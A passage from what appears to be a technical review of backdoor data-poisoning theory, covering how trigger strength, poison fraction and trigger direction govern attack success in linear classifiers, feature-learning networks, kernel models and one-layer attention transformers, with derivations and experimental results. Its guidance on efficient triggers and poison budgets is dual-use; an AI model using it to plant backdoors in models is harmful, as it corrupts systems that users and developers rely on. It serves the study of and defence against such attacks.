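Flynn and colleagues avoid such loose bounds by choosing a learner simple enough to solve. They also distinguish the trigger's strength in training, α, from its strength when the backdoor is used, α_test, which were the same in the previous analysis. The attacker chooses α freely, but α_test is fixed. For example, an attacker targeting stop signs can edit training images at will but has to fit a physical sticker on a real sign.

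The two labels, +1 and −1, are equally common. Clean inputs with label y follow a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the data varies in each direction. The attacker takes a fraction ρ of the training set, all from class −1, adds the trigger αu to each input and relabels it +1. The learner then chooses the weight vector w that minimises the average loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖², a penalty on large weights.

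Two inner products determine the result. The clean alignment k = w·μ is the average score that w gives to a clean input of class +1. The trigger alignment h = w·u is how much a trigger of length one adds to the score. A triggered test input from class −1 has an average score of α_test·h − k, so

$$\text{attack success rate} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha_{\text{test}}\,h - k}{\sigma}\right),$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

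The simplest case shows where the result comes from. Let the data have variance 1 in every direction, let μ have length one and be at right angles to u, and let the learner have ample data, almost no penalty and the squared loss ½(1 − y·w·x)². This loss pulls the score of every input, multiplied by its label, towards 1. That quantity averages k for clean examples and αh − k for poisoned ones, with variance k² + h² for both. (Weight in any other direction would only add variance, so the best w has none.) The expected loss is half of

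$$(1-\rho)(1-k)^2 + \rho\,(1 + k - \alpha h)^2 + k^2 + h^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives h = ρα(1 + k)/(1 + ρα²). Doing the same for k and substituting the result leaves

$$h(\alpha) = \frac{\rho(3-2\rho)\,\alpha}{2 + \rho(2-\rho)\,\alpha^2}.$$

This has the form Aα/(B + Cα²). Dividing the top and bottom by α turns it into A/(B/α + Cα). The two terms in the denominator have a constant product, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

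$$\alpha^2 = \frac{B}{C} = \frac{2}{\rho(2-\rho)}.$$

The trigger alignment rises up to this α and falls beyond it. The peak is at α ≈ 4.5 for ρ = 0.05 and near 10 for ρ = 0.01. The class averages are 2 apart, so these triggers are about two and five times as long as the gap between the classes. For small ρ the peak is close to 1/√ρ, so an attacker with less poison should use a stronger training trigger.

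With a weak trigger, poisoned inputs look like ordinary members of class −1 with the wrong label, and the classifier can barely distinguish the two. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned examples too easy to fit. If each one carries a trigger of length 100, a tiny weight on u is enough to give it the right score, and nothing in training pushes the weight higher. That weight then has little effect on the score at test time, when the trigger is much shorter.

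Flynn and colleagues prove that the peak exists for a broad class of convex losses, including the usual logistic loss log(1 + e^{−z}), so it does not depend on the squared loss's penalty for scores that are too high. With the logistic loss, the gradient from a well-fitted example vanishes, and h eventually falls at least as fast as (log α)/α.

More poison can backfire too. In the simple case, raising ρ increases h only while ρ²α² is below 6 − 8ρ. At α = 10, that holds up to ρ ≈ 0.21. (Wang and Arora's attention head also has an upper limit on useful poison.)

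### Why quiet directions are the most dangerous

The full theorem covers general covariance matrices and lets the number of coordinates d grow in proportion to n, so the learner never has ample data. With the squared loss, h(α) keeps the form Aα/(B + Cα²) if the trigger is nearly unrelated to the class averages, as a random direction in high dimensions would be. Let τ be a number between 0 and 1 that corrects for the shortage of data and does not depend on α, and let

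$$R = (\lambda I + \tau\Sigma)^{-1}, \qquad p = \mu^\top R\,\mu, \qquad q = u^\top R\,u.$$

The constants are then

$$A = \tau\rho q\,\bigl(1 + 2\tau(1-\rho)p\bigr), \quad B = 1 + \tau p, \quad C = \tau\rho q\,\bigl(1 + \tau(1-\rho)p\bigr).$$

The trigger's direction affects h only through q. If u is one of the principal directions of the data, with variance s², then q = 1/(λ + τs²), which is largest when s² is smallest. A and C are proportional to q, and B does not depend on it, so a larger q gives a larger h at every α. The most damaging trigger therefore lies along the direction of lowest variance.

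Weight on u adds noise to the score of every clean input, in proportion to the variance along u. When that variance is small, the classifier can rely heavily on the trigger while adding little noise. Wang and colleagues arrive at the same low-variance direction from the overlap between clean and triggered data. The two theories also agree at the extreme. As q becomes very large, αh approaches A/C, which is between 1 and 2 however small α is. A trigger along an unused direction then adds the same amount to the score whatever its length, as long as training and test triggers match.

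### Why clean accuracy rises

Stronger training triggers also improve accuracy on clean inputs. Poison with a weak trigger acts as ordinary label noise, because its inputs look like class −1 but carry the label +1. The classifier reduces its losses on them by shrinking its weight along μ. With a strong trigger, it can fit the poison through u instead. In the simple case with ρ = 0.05, k rises from 0.45 at α = 0 towards 0.487 as α grows.

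Clean accuracy is Φ(k/σ), so it depends on the ratio of k to σ, and a larger k alone does not guarantee better accuracy. With ample data, σ rises and falls almost in proportion to k. Halving every weight, for example, halves every score but changes no classification. In the simple case, clean accuracy starts at 84.1%, dips to 82.7% near α = 4.4 and then returns to 84.1%.

When d is comparable to n, the trained weights also contain random errors from the limited sample. These errors add a term to σ² that does not shrink with k, so a larger k stands out more clearly against the noise. An analysis that assumes unlimited data would miss this effect. Flynn and colleagues estimated that, for a classifier of small photographs with d/n ≈ 0.32, this term made up about 20% of the variance of the scores, while the trigger's direction contributed less than half a percent.

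The researchers trained on about 9,600 CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and cars, each made up of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The trigger was a two-by-two-pixel patch in the corner. They set ρ to 0.05, varied α from 0 to 1.5, and kept α_test at 0.5, which changes each number in the patch by about 0.14. For logistic regression, clean accuracy rose steadily with α, while the attack success rate peaked and then declined. The predicted curves closely matched the results on both the photographs and artificial, normally distributed data with the same averages and covariances.

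They then trained ResNet-18, a deep image network that none of the theorems covers, and averaged 25 runs. Clean accuracy again rose with α, and attack success again peaked at a finite value. In a separate test, they set both strengths to 0.5 and pointed the trigger along 20 principal directions of the data in turn. The attack worked best along the low-variance directions. This is better evidence about direction than the experiment with two clouds because it covers many directions in a real dataset, although it uses only one pair of classes and one network.

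### When training and test triggers match

Wang and colleagues conclude that a longer trigger makes a better attack, while Flynn and colleagues find that a longer one can make it worse. Both can be right, because the first result lets the test trigger grow with the training trigger and the second does not. The formulas for the simple case show how much this matters. For ρ = 0.05 they give these attack success rates:

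| Training strength α | Test strength fixed at 5 | Test strength equal to α |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 20% |
| 2 | 63% | 33% |
| 5 | 76% | 76% |
| 10 | 61% | 94% |
| 20 | 39% | 97% |

Without poison, the classifier would mistake 16% of class −1 for class +1. In the matched column, the trigger adds αh = Aα²/(B + Cα²) to the score. This amount never declines as α grows, because the increase in α more than makes up for any drop in the weight on u.

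Experiments with matched triggers show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues put a 3×3-pixel patch on CIFAR-10 images at ρ = 5% and raised its pixel value from 1 to 30 on a scale of 0 to 255. The share of triggered images that received the attacker's label rose from 51% to 99%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 82% to 93%, so the benefit to clean inputs does not depend on a mismatch.

An attacker can also mismatch trigger strengths deliberately, using a faint trigger in training to escape notice and a strong one at test time. For a given trained classifier, the attack success predicted by the formula always increases with α_test if h is positive. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Madry, 2019) reports a strong effect of this kind in image networks trained on clean-label poison with a trigger of reduced visibility. Wherever that faint trigger worked more than 20% of the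 time, the fully visible version worked essentially always.

A mismatch in direction is more likely to hurt the attacker. In a linear classifier, two patches that do not overlap lie at right angles, so weight learned for one has no effect on the other. Image networks are not linear, but *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) reports that attack success also depended heavily on whether the trigger kept the same location and appearance in the test image.

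The matched column usually applies to the film-review attacker, because "cf" is the same word in training and in use. Repeating the word could create a mismatch. In a linear classifier that counts words, putting ten copies of "cf" in each poisoned review gives α = 10, while putting one copy in a test review gives α_test = 1. If α = 10 is past the peak, the attacker would do better to use fewer copies in the poisoned reviews, or more in the reviews they want misclassified.

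## Do networks that learn their own features need less poison?

Flynn and colleagues' exact formulas describe linear classifiers, which can only assign weights to the numbers they receive. A neural network also computes intermediate quantities, called features, from its input, and training can change what those features respond to. If training produces a feature that responds to the trigger, the attack may succeed with less poison or a fainter trigger.

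Networks differ in how far training changes their features. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training lazy when a model with parameters θ keeps behaving like its linear approximation around the starting values θ₀:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + (\theta-\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0).$$

The gradient on the right is a list of numbers computed from x, one per parameter, and it stays the same throughout training. A network in the lazy regime is therefore a linear classifier on fixed features, though these can be complicated functions of x. In feature learning, the features adapt to the data. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, explains that for very wide networks, changing only the size of the updates to the internal features moves training from one regime to the other. He thinks the feature-learning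 end probably describes practical networks better. But the split is coarse, because quite different kinds of training all count as feature learning, as *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) points out.

### A neuron that detects the trigger

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) compares the two regimes in a model small enough to solve exactly. The data and the attack follow Flynn and colleagues' model, with class means ±μ, covariance matrix Σ and all the poison taken from class −1. Unlike in that model, the trigger has the same strength α in training and at test time. The formulas below use ρ, the poisoned share of the whole dataset. The paper uses the poisoned share of class −1, which is 2ρ because that class is half the data.

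Their model is a single quadratic neuron,

$$f(x) = w\cdot x + \tfrac{\beta}{2}(a\cdot x)^2 + c.$$

The vector a is the neuron's feature direction, and β controls how strongly the neuron responds to the square of the input's projection onto a. Seddik and Seddik fit w, β and c by least squares with unlimited data. To represent the lazy regime, they remove the quadratic term, which leaves a linear classifier. For the feature learner, they choose the a that gives the strongest response to the trigger relative to the noise in the data.

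Two numbers describe the geometry:

$$S = \sqrt{\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu}, \qquad T = \sqrt{u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u}.$$

S measures how well separated the classes are, and a clean classifier has accuracy Φ(S). T converts the trigger's length into units of noise, so a trigger of strength α has an effective length A = αT. If u is a principal direction of the data with standard deviation s, then T = 1/s, so T is large where the data vary little. In their prose, Seddik and Seddik mistakenly describe T as large along high-variance directions. The formula agrees with Flynn and colleagues' result that low-variance triggers do the most damage.

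The rest assumes that the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes (μᵀΣ⁻¹u = 0). Let t = a·x. Without poison, t has mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes, so neither t nor t² helps predict the label, and least squares sets β to zero.

Now add a little poison. The clean model gives members of class −1 an average score of −S²/(1 + S²), but the poisoned ones carry the label +1. On average their scores fall short by

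$$G = 1 + \frac{S^2}{1+S^2} = \frac{1+2S^2}{1+S^2}.$$

Least squares reduces this shortfall using whatever distinguishes the poisoned examples. To first order in ρ, the weight on each new quantity is its covariance with the shortfall divided by its variance.

- In the linear model, that quantity is t. The trigger raises it by A, so the covariance is ρAG. The variance is 1, so the weight is ρAG. A triggered test input has t ≈ A, and its score rises by ρA²G.
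- The neuron can also use t²/2, which the trigger raises by A²/2 on average. The covariance is ρA²G/2 and the variance is 1/2, which gives β = ρA²G. On a triggered test input, the quadratic term then adds βA²/2 = ρA⁴G/2.

The poison has thus created a trigger detector that the clean model lacks. The detector's effect grows with the fourth power of A because a factor of A² enters twice, once when training sets β and again when the neuron processes the trigger.

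These effects cannot grow forever, since least squares stops once it has closed the shortfall. In the limit of rare poison and a strong trigger, the attack success rates are

$$\text{linear: } \Phi\!\left(-S + \frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{\rho A^2}{1+\rho A^2}\right), \qquad \text{feature learning: } \Phi\!\left(-S + \frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{\rho A^4}{2+\rho A^4}\right).$$

To keep the success rate constant while ρ shrinks, the attacker of a linear model must keep ρα² constant, so the required strength grows like ρ^(−1/2). Against the feature learner it is ρα⁴ that must stay constant, and the strength only has to grow like ρ^(−1/4). Seddik and Seddik call the required strength, as a function of the poison fraction, the attacker's budget curve. For S = 1.5, T = 1 and a target success rate of 90%, the limiting formulas give:

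| Poisoned share of class −1 | Share of all data, ρ | Strength needed, linear | Strength needed, feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 25 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 251 | 19 |

The reduction in poison is even larger. With a trigger of strength 10, an attacker must poison about 3.1% of the data to backdoor the linear model but about 0.06% to backdoor the feature learner, roughly fifty times less.

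Both models have the same ceiling on attack success, Φ((1 + S²)/S), which is 98.5% for S = 1.5. Once least squares has closed the shortfall, triggered inputs have an average score of 1, but noise along the direction that separates the classes still gives the scores a standard deviation of S/(1 + S²). A few therefore stay below zero however strong the trigger is. The ceiling is never very restrictive, because S + 1/S is at least 2 and the success rate can always approach 97.7%. (At any fixed ρ above zero the ceiling is slightly higher.)

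Clean accuracy changes only in proportion to ρ², because the false labels shift the decision boundary slightly towards class −1 and, to first order, one class loses as much accuracy as the other gains. A defender could in principle detect the shift by measuring each class separately. But with S = 1.5 and 1% of class −1 poisoned, the accuracy on each class changes by only about 0.28 percentage points, and the change is the same for both models.

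### Does training find the feature?

Seddik and Seddik's main theorem assumes that the feature direction a is fixed at the best direction for detecting the trigger, so training only determines how much the model uses it. They also checked numerically the case where a is learned too, with 10% of class −1 poisoned and unlimited data. The learned direction had 95% of the maximum possible overlap with the trigger at A = 4 and 64% at A = 16. The attack success rate was within 0.03 of the best any direction could achieve.

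The attacker doesn't need the detector to match the trigger exactly. The quadratic detector remains the more efficient route as long as the overlap exceeds roughly (2ρ)^(1/4) of its maximum, which is about a tenth when 0.01% of class −1 is poisoned. But a random starting direction in d dimensions has a typical overlap of only 1/√d, and rare poison provides only a weak signal to move it during training. The check at 10% doesn't show whether training would find the trigger at 0.01%, or how long it would take.

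The linear model also represents the lazy regime rather poorly. Seddik and Seddik prove that a single frozen neuron pointing in a random direction can barely detect the trigger, but a wide network has many neurons. With d(d + 1)/2 frozen quadratic neurons in general position, a weighted sum can form any quadratic function of the input, including the ideal trigger detector. Least squares with unlimited data could then use that detector without learning any features. For CIFAR-10 images, this would take about 4.7 million neurons and far more data than a single neuron pointing in the right direction needs. So the theorem separates models that have a suitable quadratic feature from models that lack one, and feature learning is a way to get that feature with fewer neurons and less data.

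### Experiments on the two budget curves

Seddik and Seddik tested the formulas on synthetic data and on pairs of classes from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They used the images only to estimate means and covariances, then drew the training and test points at random from normal distributions with those values. The experiments therefore test the formulas on finite samples but not the assumption of normality. The trigger pointed along the direction of greatest variance, which is the worst choice for the attacker according to the formula for T.

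On all four datasets, the fitted slopes were close to −1/2 for the linear model and −1/4 for the quadratic neuron. The poisoned share of class −1 ranged from 1% to 36%, so the much smaller fractions where the curves diverge most remain untested. With 1% of class −1 poisoned, the results were:

| Data | Attack success at α = 1, linear / feature | Attack success at α = 5, linear / feature | Clean accuracy, linear / feature |
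|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.33 / 0.70 | 0.93 / 0.93 |
| MNIST | 0.15 / 0.97 | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.85 / 0.97 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.07 / 0.95 | 0.25 / 0.99 | 0.94 / 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.33 / 0.53 | 0.42 / 0.99 | 0.66 / 0.71 |

The most striking gap in attack success, 0.15 against 0.97 on MNIST, is hard to interpret because the two models' clean accuracies also differ, by 12 points. Under the theory, they should be the same. Something other than the trigger detector therefore separates the models, and it may account for part of the gap. The synthetic data give a cleaner comparison because the clean accuracies match. There, the feature learner is clearly more vulnerable at strength 5 but not at strength 1.

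Seddik and Seddik also trained a neural network in both a lazy and a feature-learning setting. On every dataset and at every poison fraction, a weaker trigger worked on the feature-learning version. This result supports the general claim better than the single neuron does, although no theorem covers that network.

### A network that has to find the trigger

Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, prove a result in which the network has to learn the trigger through gradient descent. Their images consist of P patches of d numbers each. One patch contains one of K class features, and the rest contain noise. The features are vectors of length one at right angles to each other. To poison an image, the attacker replaces a noise patch with the trigger, a vector of length α at right angles to every feature, and changes the label.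 The network applies the same trainable filters to every patch and adds up the results.

When a filter's response to a patch is small, its output is proportional to the cube of that response. Learning therefore accelerates, because a filter that already responds slightly to a pattern receives a larger gradient from it. If z is a filter's response to the trigger, then early in training z grows at a rate of about ρα²z², slowly at first and then very quickly. With starting weights of size σ₀, the initial response is about ασ₀, and the rapid growth begins after a time of order 1/(ρα³σ₀). Each class feature has length one and appears in a share 1/K of the images, so its rapid growth begins after about K/σ₀. The network therefore learns the trigger first if ρα³K is large. More variety among the clean features helps the attacker, since the network sees each feature less often.

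The formal theorem assumes somewhat more, namely that ρα²K is large. Then, with high probability, the network learns the trigger first and the class features later, and achieves both high attack success and high clean accuracy. The sufficient trigger strength is thus of order (ρK)^(−1/2), the same exponent as for Seddik and Seddik's linear model, even though this network learns its features. The two results don't conflict, because Li and Liu do not prove that a weaker trigger would fail.

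Their theorem also requires extremely high-dimensional data, because nP²K must be much smaller than √d. With 6,000 training images, d would have to be well above 36 million numbers per patch even if P and K were both 1, while a whole MNIST image has 784.

In Li and Liu's experiments, real networks needed less poison than the condition suggests. They trained a small convolutional network to distinguish the digits 0 and 5, using a patch as the trigger. For the attack to succeed more than 95% of the time, they had to poison 4% of the data with 4,000 images and 2% with 10,000. For every training set in that range, 160 to 200 poisoned examples were enough. Li and Liu read this as support for their theory, but for a given trigger their condition requires m to grow in proportion to n. The percentage may have fallen because every run made 80 passes over its data, so the larger sets also got more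 training steps.

The amount of poison needed depended less on trigger strength than either budget curve predicts. With 6,000 images, making the patch fully opaque instead of half transparent lowered it from 7% to 4%. Doubling α should cut it by a factor of 4 under the linear law and 16 under the feature-learning law. Opacity is only a rough measure of α, and the experiment varied the poison in steps of one percentage point, but a 16-fold drop would still have been easy to see.

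### Lazy models can be easy to poison

Work on fixed features complicates the idea that lazy models are safer. *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (Hayase and Oh, 2022) uses the linear approximation to design poison. The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output at two inputs, ∇f(x)·∇f(x′). When this kernel is fixed, a formula gives the trained model's predictions, so an attacker can adjust the poisoned images to maximise attack success without retraining the network each time.

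For a network that distinguished trucks from deer, the trigger was a pattern of faint vertical stripes:

| Poisoned images, m | Kernel model, optimised poison | Real network, optimised poison | Real network, ordinary poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.2% | 11.0% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 95.2% | 72.1% | 21.3% |
| 30 | 96.4% | 90.7% | 49.6% |

Ordinary poison needed 300 images to reach 89.3% success on the real network. The kernel model, which is lazy by construction, was far more vulnerable than the network it approximated, so lazy models are not always hard to poison. This is consistent with Seddik and Seddik's theorem, because their attacker adds a fixed trigger to random examples and their linear model has much simpler features. Vulnerability also depends heavily on which fixed features the model uses. With the Laplace kernel, another standard choice, ten optimised images gave only 11% success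 even on the images used to design them.

Hayase and Oh computed these attacks and did not prove how much poison is necessary or sufficient. They do have an exact formula for the effect of one poisoned example x_p on the prediction for a triggered input x_a in kernel regression. Write φ⊥(x) for the part of x's feature vector that no combination of clean training examples can reproduce. The prediction changes by

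$$\frac{\varphi_\perp(x_p)\cdot\varphi_\perp(x_a)}{\|\varphi_\perp(x_p)\|^2}\,\bigl(y_p - f(x_p)\bigr),$$

where f is the model without the poison and y_p is the false label. If φ⊥ is proportional to the trigger's length, the fraction is α_test/α, so a fainter training trigger makes the attack stronger. The reason is that this model must fit every training example exactly, and it can only fit a false label on a nearly clean image by reacting very strongly to the slight difference. The optimised images did carry a fainter pattern than the test images, and it was fainter the fewer of them there were. In Flynn and colleagues' noisy setting, where the model can leave an example unfitted, a very faint training trigger fails instead.

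The kernel also had to come from a network that had already learned its features, and Hayase and Oh used one trained on clean data. Ten images optimised with the kernel of the same network at its random starting point succeeded only 11.3% of the time on the real network, and ten optimised with the kernel of an infinitely wide network succeeded 23.1% of the time. Both attacks worked well on the kernels they were designed for. The lazy approximation was therefore useful for this network when taken around the trained weights, but poor when taken around the starting weights.

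Language models may behave similarly during fine-tuning. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's tangent kernel changes during fine-tuning but keeps nearly the same direction, so training mostly amplifies existing features. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes fine-tuning lazy by penalising movement away from the pretrained parameters. Even then, the model differs from Seddik and Seddik's linear classifier because pretraining has already supplied a rich set of features. If one of these features responds to the trigger, an attacker who poisons the fine-tuning data does not need the model to learn a new one, whereas an attacker who poisons pretraining data may have to rely on training to build it. Seddik and Seddik suggest that their flatter curve helps explain why the poison count for language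 models stays nearly constant, but their formulas contain only the fraction ρ, not a count.

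## When does a trigger control what a transformer attends to?

A trigger can also control a transformer's output by receiving nearly all of an attention head's weight. Wang and Arora prove that gradient descent can produce such a backdoor in a one-layer, one-head transformer if the trigger strength α and the poison fraction ρ stay within certain limits.

### One head and one learnable token

The model takes an input X of T tokens, each a vector of d numbers, and appends a learnable vector p, which does the job of BERT's special classification token. The model's answer is the sign of

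$$f(X) = \nu^\top X^\top\,\mathrm{softmax}(XWp).$$

The matrix W merges the query and key matrices into one. XWp is then a list of T attention scores, one per token, and the softmax converts them into weights s₁, …, s_T that add up to 1. The vector ν is the prediction head, which gives each token x_t a value ν·x_t. Written out, the output is

$$f(X) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t\,(\nu\cdot x_t).$$

The head determines which answer each token supports, and attention determines how much each token counts toward the average. An average can't lie outside the range of its numbers, so a triggered negative review can be classified as positive only if at least one of its tokens has a positive value.

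Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its relevant tokens are μ_y plus random noise, where μ₊₁ and μ₋₁ are fixed vectors for the two classes. Its other tokens are irrelevant and are just normally distributed noise. In a film review, "dreadful" would be a relevant token and "Tuesday" an irrelevant one.

To poison an input, the attacker replaces some of its irrelevant tokens with the trigger αμ̃₋ᵧ and changes the label from y to −y. The vectors μ̃ are as long as the class signals μ, so α is the trigger's length relative to the class signal's. The relevant tokens stay in place, so a poisoned review still contains "dreadful" but is labeled positive. The attack uses one trigger to turn negative inputs positive and another to turn positive inputs negative, so "cf" alone would cover only one direction. Trigger tokens carry no noise and are identical in every poisoned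 example from the same class.

Wang and Arora write the training loss after τ steps as L(p(τ), W, ν). Only p has a time index, so gradient descent appears to adjust p and leave W and ν fixed. Fixing W loses little generality. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies the same model and proves that, with matching starting points and step sizes, training W with p fixed gives exactly the same attention as training p with W fixed.

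Fixing ν matters more because training can then change how much attention each token gets but not the token's value, so the head must give μ̃₊₁ a positive value before training starts. This suits a trigger that a pretrained model already associates with one class, but suits "cf" less well because training has to give that string a meaning as well as increase the attention it gets.

### What the theorem guarantees

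After enough training steps, the following hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

- The model gives every training example its label, including the false labels on the poisoned ones.
- It misclassifies a new clean input with probability at most δ.
- It gives a new triggered input its true label with probability at most δ.

A model could fit the false labels without learning a backdoor, for example by using an accidental feature of an irrelevant token in a poisoned review. That feature would not help the attacker on new triggered inputs, which have different noise and share only the trigger with the poisoned examples. The guarantee for triggered inputs therefore means that the model relies on the trigger.

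The theorem sets a lower limit on α, which rises as ρ falls, and an upper limit on ρ, which falls as α rises. For long inputs, the upper limit on ρ also falls as T grows. Using more trigger tokens per relevant token in each poisoned input lowers the minimum α but also lowers the maximum ρ.

Wang and Arora give one combination that satisfies both limits, in which α grows in proportion to T, ρ shrinks in proportion to 1/T², and the numbers of relevant and trigger tokens keep a constant ratio. The unstated constants are ignored in the following estimates for the two sets of film reviews in Kirci and Gursoy's experiments. For the 19-word reviews of SST2, the trigger would be 19 times as strong as the class signal, and ρ would be 0.28%, or about 19 of the 6,920 training reviews. For the 234-word reviews of IMDB, α would be 234 and ρ about 0.0018%, which is less than half a review in a training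 set of 22,500. Other combinations may satisfy the limits, but this one requires a very strong and very rare trigger when inputs are long.

The two guarantees about new inputs also depend on what Wang and Arora call trajectory conditions. Going by the name, these restrict the path that training takes as well as the data. If so, even an attacker who knows α, ρ and T can't be sure before training the model that the theorem applies.

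Like other theorems that favour the attacker, this one gives sufficient conditions only.

### How poison pulls on attention

The gradient for p shows how a small amount of poison can redirect attention. Let γ_it = y_i(ν·x_it) be the support that token t gives to the label of example i. It is positive if the token favours the label and negative if it favours the other one. Let γ̄_i be the average support in that example, weighted by attention. One step of gradient descent then changes p in proportion to

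$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1+e^{\bar\gamma_i}}\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_{it}\,(\gamma_{it}-\bar\gamma_i)\,W^\top x_{it}.$$

Each step moves p towards the tokens that support the label more than average, and away from those that support it less. The fraction in front of the inner sum shrinks as the model fits the example better.

In a clean negative review, "dreadful" supports the label, so training increases the attention given to it. In a poisoned review labelled positive, "cf" supports the label and "dreadful" opposes it, so training on that review moves p towards "cf" and away from "dreadful".

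The roles of α and ρ can be seen by calculating only the first step, which is far simpler than the proof. Suppose there is no noise, W is the identity matrix, p starts at zero, and the class signals and triggers are at right angles to one another. Let the class signals have length one and values of +1 and −1, so a trigger token has a value of size α. Each input has one relevant token, each poisoned input also has one trigger token, and T is large.

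At the start, all tokens get equal attention and all examples count about equally. A fraction 1 − ρ of the examples moves p towards the relevant tokens and a fraction ρ moves it away, so after one step these tokens' attention scores are proportional to 1 − 2ρ. The trigger's score is proportional to ρα³. One factor of α comes from the trigger's support for the false label, another from the length of the vector that p moves along, and the third from the length of the trigger token in a new input.

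The trigger's score overtakes the relevant token's at α = 2 when ρ = 0.1, and at about α = 4.6 when ρ = 0.01.

Wang and Arora's synthetic experiments also used one relevant token and one trigger token. Their results line up with the calculation:

| α | ρ | Relevant token's score, 1 − 2ρ | Trigger's score, ρα³ | Measured clean accuracy | Measured accuracy on triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
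| 4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 25.6 | 0.691 | 0.0 |

In the second row, the trigger affects p so little that attention goes to the relevant token even when the trigger is present. In the third row, the trigger scores much higher than the relevant token, but the poison also cancels two thirds of the movement towards the relevant tokens. This cancellation is worse for short inputs. The relevant token's score is exactly (1 − 2ρ)(1 − 1/T) − ρα/T, which for α = 4 and ρ = 0.4 is negative when T is below 9. The first step would then turn attention away from the words that carry the true class.

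Wang and Arora's third run fails differently from the linear classifiers Flynn and colleagues studied, where a trigger that was too strong in training weakened the backdoor itself. In the third run, the backdoor works perfectly but clean accuracy drops, so a user who tests the model on held-out data would notice.

The calculation also shows that the attacker's advantage comes only partly from attention. If the model attends equally to all tokens of a triggered input, the trigger contributes α and the relevant token contributes −1, so any trigger with α above 1 already produces the wrong answer. Training on clean data alone would correct this by raising attention on relevant tokens until they outweigh a trigger that p does not respond to. To prevent this correction, the poisoned data must keep attention on the trigger high enough as attention on the relevant token grows.

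Three settings are too few to locate the limits on α and ρ. They show one success and one failure, on opposite sides of those limits, in data drawn from the kind of distribution the theorem assumes.

### Where training would end without noise

The first step gives the initial direction of p, but the theorem concerns a model after long training. Tarzanagh and colleagues work out where such training leads. Pick one token a_i in each training input, and write k_it = Wᵀx_it for the vector that determines a token's attention score. Then look for the shortest p that gives every picked token a clear lead over the others in its input:

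$$\min_p \|p\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad p\cdot(k_{i a_i}-k_{it})\ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } t\ne a_i.$$

The solution is the max-margin direction for that choice of tokens. Multiplying it by a large number R makes every lead at least R, so nearly all the attention in each input goes to the picked token. The softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly 1, and training can always lower the loss a little more by making p longer, so the length of p grows without limit while its direction converges.

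Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that if each input has a single token with the highest support, the direction of the best p of length at most R approaches the max-margin direction for those tokens as R grows. This holds for a wide range of loss functions because the effect comes from the exponentials in the softmax. They saw the same behaviour in a vision transformer, which treats image patches as tokens. Over 400 passes through CIFAR-10, its attention narrowed from an even spread to a few patches as the attention weights of its last layer grew.

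In the noise-free example above, the picked tokens are the relevant token in each clean input and the trigger in each poisoned one. The relevant token must beat the irrelevant tokens by 1 in clean inputs. In poisoned inputs, the trigger must beat the relevant token by another 1. The shortest p that does both is

$$p = \mu_{+1}+\mu_{-1}+\frac{2}{\alpha}\,(\tilde\mu_{+1}+\tilde\mu_{-1}).$$

A relevant token then has an attention score of 1 and a trigger token has a score of α · 2/α = 2, so neither score depends on α or ρ. If training reached this direction and p kept growing, one poisoned example from each class would be enough to plant the backdoor, however faint the trigger. This is because the model, like Manoj and Blum's idealised learner, would have to fit every training example.

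In this setting, the limits on α and ρ have to come from something the example leaves out. One candidate is training time, since rare or faint poison moves p slowly. Another is that gradient descent may select different tokens from those selected by the best p of a given length. Tarzanagh and colleagues' proof that gradient descent converges to the best tokens from any starting point covers only the case of a single training input whose other tokens all have equal support. In general, they guarantee convergence only if p starts long enough and close enough to a max-margin direction. The tokens it selects then need only have more support than their nearest rivals, so they may not be the best ones.

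The attacker would get a poor solution of this kind if attention in a poisoned review settled on an irrelevant token that happened to favour the false label. The training loss would still be low, but the trigger would have little effect.

### Competition from noise

A model can also fit its training data by using the noise in it. In high dimensions, the noise in one training example is nearly at right angles to the noise in all the others. Training can therefore adjust p separately for each example, so that attention picks whichever token gives the required answer. Each adjustment fits its own example but has almost no effect on new inputs.

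*Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2025) examines how this interacts with false labels. Benign overfitting means a model fits its training data perfectly, including wrong labels, and still does well on new data. Sakamoto and Sato use the same attention model as Wang and Arora. They train both W and p but freeze a pretrained head that already gives the two class signals the right values.

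In their data, one token in each input carries the full signal for the true class, and another carries a much weaker signal for the wrong class. Some other tokens can also carry a weak signal for the true class, and the rest are noise. A small share of the training examples are mislabeled at random rather than by an attacker, and no trigger marks them.

The result depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d), where σ is the standard deviation of each coordinate of the noise.

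- If SNR² is much larger than 1/n, training reaches a point where the model fits the correctly labelled examples and ignores the false labels. It is accurate on new inputs.
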